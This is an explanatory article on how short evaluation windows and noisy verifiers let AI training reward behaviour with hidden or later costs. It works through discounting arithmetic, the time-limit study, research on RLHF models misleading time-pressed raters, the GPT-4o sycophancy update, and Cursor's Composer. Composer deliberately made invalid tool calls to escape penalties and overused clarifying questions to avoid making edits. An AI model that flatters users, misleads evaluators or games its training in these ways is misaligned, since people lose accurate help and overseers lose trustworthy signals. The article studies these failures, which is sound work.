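# Evaluation window length and the exploitation of short-horizon or noisy reward signals in AI training

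## Evaluation windows, noisy rewards and reward hacking

Developers train AI systems on scores and use further scores to decide which version to release. Each score covers a limited stretch of time and contains some error. The evaluation window is the stretch of time, steps or observations whose results count toward the score. A chatbot's window often closes once a rater has read a single answer, although the user may act on the advice for months. A coding agent's window may close after a run of automatic tests, although somebody will have to maintain the code for years. True value is everything the designer cares about in a behavior's results, including what happens after the window closes. The proxy is the measured quantity that stands in for true value.

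A poor proxy can do little harm until someone optimizes it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Short windows and noisy measurements both allow this. A longer window includes late harm in the score, but it also lets more chance events affect each measurement. Training over many steps can also reinforce multi-step reward hacking, in which the high reward depends on at least two steps together.

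### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a system's behavior through trial and reward. The system, or agent, takes an action in an environment and receives a number as its reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert gives a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the heater switches on and off at random. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

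Most actions have consequences beyond the next reward, so the training method works with the return, a weighted sum of the rewards that follow an action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the weights shrink. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. It can also be interpreted as risk, since the agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step.

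The effective horizon of an agent with discount factor γ is 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of future steps whose rewards still matter. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a rule of thumb, so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of about 100 steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives 20 steps, or two seconds. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward and is usually called myopic.

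The choice of γ can reverse which action is best, even when the environment and rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The best policy therefore takes the right branch at moderate values of γ and the left branch at very small and very large ones. When γ is small, the gain of 50 is discounted to almost nothing, and when γ is near 1, the later loss nearly cancels it.

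Designers of tasks with a known, fixed length can set γ = 1 and add up the rewards. For tasks that never end, an alternative to discounting is to maximize the long-run average reward per step, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a separate category.

### How language models get their rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

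The time structure of RLHF is unusual. Lambert points out that the standard setup treats a whole answer as a single action: one prompt, one answer, one reward, and the episode is over. Developers usually set γ = 1, which here has nothing to do with patience, since there is no second step to discount. Nothing that happens to the user afterwards enters the reward unless the rater happened to foresee it. (Developers can model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode, but that is not the default.)

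Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks the output of the model being trained. For example, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes out its working and a final answer. A short program extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's function against unit tests, which are small checks with known correct outputs, and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass. Some setups give partial credit.

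In RLHF, the reward model's score is at best correlated with what users want. Lambert describes a familiar pattern in which this score keeps rising during training while quality, measured another way, peaks and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Here the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of quality. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a common result, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case.

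Lambert thinks models trained with RLVR are robust to over-optimization where a program can check the answer, and gives this as the reason most setups need no reward model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) are more wary in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response consisting of one colon. Even a flawless unit test covers only the run it checks, so it can't show whether the next programmer can extend the code, which happens after the evaluation window.

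### What goes into a score

Call the true value of a behavior V and cut it at the moment the window closes, so that V = V_in + V_after. The score S contains only the first part, plus whatever the measurement gets wrong:

S = V_in + b + e

Here b is systematic error, which is tied to some property of the response, and e is random error, which does not depend on anything in the response once it is settled whether the answer is right. Subtracting true value from the score leaves

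S − V = b + e − V_after

A behavior scores too high if its costs come after the evaluation window (a negative V_after). It also scores too high if it has a feature that the verifier wrongly rewards, such as a confident tone or a particular phrase, because that feature raises b. The remaining term, e, is luck. A model cannot learn to produce luck, but a developer who tries many versions and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one with a high e.

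Other papers have split rewards in similar ways. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a "spurious" feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward. Neither formula has a separate term for late consequences. Separating them from measurement error is useful because the two have different remedies, as the arithmetic below shows.

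The size of the gap between a reward and the true objective is a bad guide to how much damage it does. The order in which the reward ranks responses matters more, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified when that order differs from the true objective's. A verifier that adds 100 points to every response is harmless because the order doesn't change. A verifier that reverses one verdict in ten at random gives right answers 0.9 on average and wrong answers 0.1, so right answers still score higher on average, but by a smaller margin. A small bonus for a particular phrase can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

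### Two policies over ten weeks

Suppose a company is choosing between two policies for an automated sales agent. Policy A earns 3 a week. Policy B earns 10 in the first week, perhaps by pressing customers hard, and loses 1 each week after that as they cancel. After n weeks, A has earned 3n and B has earned 11 − n. These totals are equal at n = 2.75, so B looks better in an evaluation of one or two weeks, and A looks better in one of three weeks or more.

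With noise added, each policy's weekly result varies at random with a standard deviation of 10, independently across weeks and copies. The difference between the total results of one copy of A and one copy of B over n weeks then has a standard deviation of 10√(2n). Averaging over m copies of each policy divides that by √m. The last column below gives the number of copies of each policy needed for the gap between them to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

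| Weeks counted | Total for A | Total for B | Leader | Standard deviation of the difference (one copy each) | Copies of each needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | B by 7 | 14 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | A by 1 | 24 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | A by 9 | 32 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 1 | A by 29 | 45 | 10 |

At ten weeks, about 10 copies of each policy are enough to identify the right one with confidence. A one-week test needs only 17 copies of each to reach the same confidence, but it identifies the wrong one. If the noise is normally distributed, a company that runs one copy of each for a week will pick B, the wrong policy, 69 percent of the time. That rises to 98 percent with 17 copies and is nearly certain with 100. Averaging over more copies reduces noise but doesn't correct the error caused by too short a window, so the company spends money on extra copies that nearly eliminate its 31 percent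 chance of choosing correctly by accident.

In the three-week row, the window is just long enough to put the policies in the right order, but the test is useless in practice because the lead is 1 point and the noise is 24 points.

From there on, a longer test helps, because A's lead grows by 4 every week while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of weeks. This depends on B's losses continuing. Suppose instead that B loses 10 in the second week and then earns 3 a week, like A. A's lead is then 6 from week two onward. Establishing that lead would take 45 copies of each policy in a two-week test and 223 in a ten-week test, because the last eight weeks add noise but no information about the choice. Lengthening the window is therefore useful only up to the point where the choice stops affecting rewards.

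Systematic error has a different effect. Suppose B is the original policy again, but it also finds a way to add 4 unearned points to each weekly report. It then reports 14 points in the first week and 3 in every later week. This keeps it 11 points ahead of A in total, however long the test runs and however many copies the company pays for, so somebody has to audit the reports.

### Measuring, optimizing and looking

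People use "window" and "horizon" loosely for at least three quantities. The evaluation window is the period whose results count toward the score. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps of reward that the training method credits to an action. The third quantity is the time, or the amount of material, that a rater gets before judging. A developer can lengthen any of them without changing the others.

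The sales agent shows how the first two can differ. Suppose the company records results indefinitely but trains with a discount factor. A's discounted total is 3/(1−γ) and B's is 10 − γ/(1−γ), so A comes out ahead only when γ is above 7/11, or about 0.64. That corresponds to an effective horizon of 2.75 weeks, the same point at which the running totals crossed. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 6 for A and 9 for B, so training will settle on B even if the log contains years of B's losses. Conversely, if recording stops after one week, raising γ to 1 changes nothing, because there are no later rewards to credit. Under the average-reward criterion, the first week has no effect, and A wins with an average of 3 per week against −1 for B.

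A training method can also deliberately optimize over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge actions. Farquhar and colleagues optimize over a single step, equivalent to γ = 0, but let the immediate reward include an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

Even when every relevant consequence falls inside the window, a rater can run out of viewing time before finding a flaw. In the terms used above, this is a source of b, and extending the window by a month would not reduce it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect on models of that time. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage, and ten minutes to judge a program, for which they could write and run their own test cases. They approved the model's output more often after RLHF than before it, although correctness had not improved. Their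 error rate rose, including the rate at which they accepted wrong answers. They had the same time limits for both versions of the model and did not know which one they were judging, so training must have changed the outputs in a way that made wrong answers harder to catch in the time available.

Automated judges have a similar problem. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent operating a computer has finished its task, showing them five screenshots in its main setup. On one outside benchmark, 88 percent of the judges' errors were false positives, meaning failures passed as successes. On tasks longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. *OSReward* attributes this to the last five screenshots being unable to confirm that a long task was completed. This is plausible, since an early mistake may leave no trace on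 the final screens, but showing more screenshots may not be enough to fix the problem, because no judge improved steadily as it received more of them.

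## How a short window rewards behavior with later costs

Policy B won the one-week test in the sales example because its cancellations came later. The general case takes a line of algebra. Suppose an action gains g at once and costs c after d steps, while doing nothing scores zero. If the window stays open for at least d more steps, the action adds g − γᵈc to the return. If the window closes sooner, the action adds g. Training therefore reinforces the action if either of these holds:

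- the window closes before the cost arrives
- g > γᵈc

In the first case, the size of the cost makes no difference. An action that gains 1 point today and bankrupts the company next month scores 1 point. In the second case, the cost does count, but it has to exceed the gain by a factor of 1/γᵈ before training discourages the action. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, that factor is about 152. It changes quickly with both quantities:

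| Discount factor | Cost after 10 steps | Cost after 100 steps | Cost after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 169 | 137 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 152 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Making a harm more severe does little to offset its delay. With γ = 0.99, a harm ten times as large as the gain deters the action only if it arrives within 229 steps, and a harm a hundred times as large only if it arrives within 458. Each further tenfold increase adds another 229 steps.

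A short window also penalizes actions whose downsides come before their benefits. An assistant that tells a user his business plan is weak may lose some approval now but save him a lot of money next year. If the window closes after the answer, the score includes only the lost approval.

When the agent acts within an episode also matters. If the penalty for an action arrives 500 steps later, a 1,000-step episode includes the penalty for acting at step 100 but not at step 600. An agent that can't tell how far along it is and takes the action at times spread evenly over the episode avoids the penalty half the time, which doubles the factor of 152 to 304. An agent that can tell the time can do better still by saving the action for the second half.

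### Episodes that end on a clock

Many reinforcement learning setups end each episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) examines how that cutoff affects what agents learn. In its smallest example, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 on every step spent there. In a ten-step episode, jumping immediately earns 1 − 9 = −8, and jumping on the last step earns 1. Without the time as an input, the agent can't identify the last step, so its best policy is to stay in A. If it receives the number of steps remaining, it can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump.

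A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper was rewarded for moving forward in episodes of 300 steps. When its inputs included the time remaining, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. This gained some distance, but the leap would generally have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. The agent did not learn to do this when the time remaining was left out of its inputs.

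Risk-taking can change near a deadline for the same reason. In another test problem, a car sits in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only by reaching an exit. Waiting has a 50 percent chance of moving it forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of moving it forward but a 10 percent chance of causing a crash. If the car is one slot from the exit and has unlimited time, waiting always succeeds eventually, while repeated overtaking succeeds about 89 percent of the time. If only one step is left, overtaking is better because it has an 80 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for waiting, and a crash scores zero, the same as a missed exit.

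Whether this behavior counts as reward hacking depends on whether the task really ends at the deadline. A sprinter who falls just after crossing the finish line has done nothing wrong. For tasks that end at a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains. This improved a common training algorithm's performance on several of 19 standard control tasks, sometimes by a lot. Without knowing the remaining time, the agent can't distinguish some situations that have different future rewards, so it learns an inaccurate average of them.

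Often, though, the cutoff is only a convenience. Developers use short episodes to show the agent many different situations, and they want a policy that keeps working after the cutoff. A clock is then the wrong remedy, since it helps the agent exploit the ending. The alternative is to bootstrap past the cutoff. The agent already maintains a value estimate, v, which is its prediction of the return from a given state. At a cutoff, a careless implementation treats everything afterwards as worth zero. Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces that zero with the estimate for the final state, S_T:

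G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T + γᵀv(S_T)

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, state B gives a reward of −1 per step forever, so its value is −100. Jumping to B on the last step is now worth 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent has no reason to do it. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of at most 300 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where the agent pushes a cube to a series of targets, an agent trained on 50-step episodes performed well over 1,000 steps.

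So a short training episode need not produce short-sighted behavior, but the agent has to learn its value estimate from experience. It can learn that B is a trap only because it sometimes jumps early and experiences the result. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and they suggest starting episodes from varied states so that the agent sees enough of the environment. This is easy in Hopper. But a chatbot trained on single answers never has an episode that begins with a user who took its advice last month, so it has no experience from which to estimate how that user is doing.

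### Raters who run out of time

A time limit on raters has a similar effect, although the problem is measurement error rather than a delayed consequence. If a rater has three minutes, a flaw that takes eight minutes to find won't reduce the model's reward.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, provides the best-known measurements, made under the limits described earlier of three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. Groups of three to five people had already determined the correct answers without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its hidden tests, an average of 34. Wen and colleagues hired 35 readers and 10 student programmers,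 sampled 250 questions for each task, and paid more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built from general chat preferences and once with one built from judgments on reading questions. No comparable data existed for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the programming model received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

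| Task and training reward | Change in approval, points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Laziness doesn't explain this, because readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The outputs had become harder to check. Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and the code was slower to read because it had fewer helper functions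 and more complicated control flow. In the reading task, the model's invented evidence became more convincing.

The study used a single time limit per task, so it can't show how much of the damage a longer limit would have prevented. It also has a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training pipeline had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. They estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passage. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could improve little except the argument for whatever answer the model gave.

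Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-preferences version with full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with about 50 percent throughout the original. They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but restored the truncation, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So truncation explains most of the lost learning, and something about the older model or its prompting contributed to the hacking. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading setup or the programming experiment. In programming, the pipeline had truncated about a third of the prompts, and a tight limit on output length may also have encouraged dense code.

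The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Some real raters do work this way, but the experiment is an extreme case, because a person with three minutes can look up one quotation and this reward model could look up none. The experiment is therefore better evidence about rewards that include almost no checking than about ordinary RLHF, and the increases in the table are probably larger than a well-run pipeline would produce.

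The direction of the effect has some independent support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. All four kinds of misleading language it tracked became more common on its marketplace benchmark, and its other two benchmarks showed similar trends. These ratings came before anyone had seen how a purchase or decision turned out, and satisfaction can be quite different once people know the outcome.

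### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that models in real products have learned to mislead people, which they attribute to training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The clearest public example is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over two days, starting Thursday, April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

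In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This seems to be a clear example of an evaluation window that was too short. A user clicks thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, but any harm from following the answer, such as by quitting a job or cutting off a relative, comes much later.

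OpenAI's longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

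An example with invented numbers shows how adding a user-click signal can lead training to encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering answer loses 3 points on the primary reward and gains 5 on clicks. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and clicks have 0.2, flattery changes the total by −2.4 + 1.0 = −1.4, and training discourages it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −1.8 + 2.0 = +0.2, and training encourages it. Only the weights differ, and both signals are as accurate as before. If the same shift were made in two equal steps, the change would be −0.6 after the first and positive only after the second, so testing either step alone from the original weights would not show that the two together encourage flattery.

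OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results over their impressions.

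The short window alone is unlikely to explain this, because testers noticed the change of tone in ordinary conversations, without waiting months to see how users fared. Much of the error was in the term b from the earlier formula, because people tend to rate agreement highly and their clicks reflected that tendency. Harm that appeared later added to this error.

A somewhat longer window would not have helped either if it measured the wrong thing. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, four employees said that users of the version in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily. Next-day return visits are measured later than clicks, but they favored the same model. They can't separate helpfulness from flattery, because people return to tools that offer either.

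OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgment. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early test phase that users can join. In August 2025, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It said in the same post that it still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness.

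Some harms would go undetected even if the evaluation window covered a whole conversation. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should optimize assistants for users' long-term well-being, describes a person who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable thing to say once. After weeks of such answers, the person may have put off an honest look at the situation. The harm comes from the repetition, so a rater who sees one conversation at a time would have no reason to rate any answer badly.

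Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users about regret or progress days or weeks later, first to evaluate models and then, if the measures prove valid, to train them. The obvious objections are that such surveys are noisy, few people will answer them, and companies would need to collect sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues grant most of this but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good reason to collect the data, but the data may still be too imprecise to train on, so starting with evaluation is the sensible part of the plan.

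### Training a coding model on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. The company releases a version of the model, records what users do with its work, converts those reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. Most tasks are short, and feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour.

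Training on real users is attractive because a simulated coding environment can reproduce the computer well, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to reproduce. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how long an edit has to remain in the code to count as kept.

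Composer also found two ways to cheat, one of which used invalid tool calls. Composer calls tools to do things like read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example receives no reward or penalty. A discarded example also produces no update, so it can't reward the invalid call directly. A plausible explanation is that training kept lowering the probability of the failed attempts that remained in the data, and some of that probability shifted to invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

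In the other hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking less attractive than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

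The main fault behind both the broken tool calls and the clarifying questions was a missing outcome, not a short window. If the window were longer but the recording rules stayed the same, Composer would still benefit from broken tool calls because Cursor would still discard those examples. A longer window could help with the clarifying questions if the reward also changed to score the finished task, since that reward would eventually include the time a user wasted on unnecessary questions. If the reward scored only written code, Composer could keep asking questions for as long as the window stayed open.

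A hack that depended only on the short window would look different. For example, Composer might write code that works at first but that nobody can modify six months later. Jackson and colleagues report no such case, but this is weak reassurance because feedback that arrives within an hour is unlikely to reveal one.

One argument for live training is that it makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just earns the model a higher score, but real users will object if their task isn't done, and their complaints alert developers to each attempted hack. The argument also holds that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

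GPT-4o complicates this argument because its clicks and favorable A/B results came from real users, yet both were misleading. The kind of task partly explains this. A programmer can run the code to check the model's answer, whatever its tone, and often gets a result within minutes. Someone who asks whether his business idea is brilliant has no such check, and he is also the person rating the answer. The newsletter Interconnects, in a commentary on the GPT-4o release, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Cursor's users also do both, so their protection comes from the compiler and the test suite. These can show whether the code works today, but they are much less useful for judging whether the design is sound, where the user may have only the model's confident explanation to go on.

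Cursor's own examples don't quite fit the argument either. Cursor noticed the excess of clarifying questions in an aggregate statistic, and its account of the discovery doesn't mention user objections. Real use did expose GPT-4o's behavior within about two days of the full release, which gives the argument some support. But everyone already had the model by then, and the user reactions that OpenAI had built into its reward and its A/B test had not been enough to stop it.

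Frequent releases mean that the data come from nearly the same model that Cursor is training, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. But at one release every five hours, a flaw that takes two days to notice can persist through nine more versions. A harm that takes a week to appear would show up more than 30 versions later, when it may be difficult to tell which update caused it.

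Cursor expects the feedback to slow down on its own. As agents take on longer jobs in the background, users may return only every few hours and then judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect these judgments to be less frequent but clearer. Judging later should bring more of the consequences inside the window, but it will also leave fewer rewards to learn from. They already describe the signal as noisy enough to need large batches of data before any progress shows.

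## Random reward errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Cursor's large batches average out random errors but not systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained the same small model on arithmetic with several faulty verifiers. One accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and the model finished with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent with a perfect verifier. Another accepted every answer that contained a certain keyword, and the model finished with 0.6 percent accuracy.

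A verifier that can only accept or reject has two error rates. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FP − FN

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

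### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Many RLVR setups use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. How fast the model improves therefore depends on the gap between the average advantage of right answers and that of wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap for random errors:

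1. A right answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, so its average reward is 1 − FN.
2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 1 with probability FP, so its average reward is FP.
3. The difference is 1 − FN − FP, which is J.
4. Subtracting the group mean lowers both averages equally, so the difference is still J.
5. Dividing by σ gives a gap of J/σ.

If FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, then J = 0.5. A right answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. If 40 percent of the model's answers are right, the average reward is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, and σ = √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. The gap is 0.5/0.49 = 1.02. The errors halve the learning signal, since a perfect verifier would give the same average reward and the same σ but a gap of 1/0.49 = 2.04.

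The loss is larger when the model is nearly always right, because σ changes too. If 90 percent of answers are right, a perfect verifier gives a σ of 0.3 and a gap of 3.33. The faulty verifier still rejects three in ten right answers, so σ is 0.48 and the gap is 1.05, or 31 percent of the gap with a perfect verifier.

Rad and colleagues then write an equation for w, the share of wrong answers, as training proceeds with learning rate η:

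dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gets some answers right and some wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, though individual runs may drift.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

### When noise lowers the end point

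In this model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and noise only affects how long that takes. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, and J stays positive as the model changes.
- The model gets some answers right before training. If it never does, training has nothing to reinforce.
- Updates are small, and luck within each group averages out.
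- Nothing pulls the model back toward its starting point.
- Training lasts as long as it needs to.

Many setups do penalize the model for drifting from the original. Accuracy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so accuracy settles at a lower level however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi report that models El Mansouri and colleagues trained with such a penalty, for a fixed number of passes through the data, lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points to random flips. Part of that loss may have occurred because the training left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update.

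When the training budget is fixed, slower learning can also leave the model less accurate at the end. Rad and colleagues find that, late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors therefore requires training for about 3 times as long in the first case and 10 times as long in the second.

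### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They changed some of the unit-test verdicts at random during training, then measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unaltered verdicts. They applied no penalty for drift and averaged each result over five runs.

| J | FP | FN | Solved at first attempt |
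|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, with every noisy run still behind, so it can't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 looks large for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing J down further.

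The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so false positives do more harm than false negatives here. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, because in it learning finishes faster without false negatives. Early training probably explains the difference better. When about 13 percent of programs are right, a verifier with only false negatives rewards about 4 percent of all programs, which gives σ = 0.19 and a gap of 1.6. A verifier with only false positives rewards 74 percent, which gives σ = 0.44 and a gap of 0.7. In groups of eight, the verifier with only false negatives still has an advantage, but a smaller one, because most of its groups contain no reward and produce no update.

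Training on mathematics showed more tolerance of reward errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, studied a larger Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped. That was less than 4 points below the 75.85 percent it reached with clean rewards, even though J was only 0.2. With half the questions flipped, J was zero and the model did not learn.

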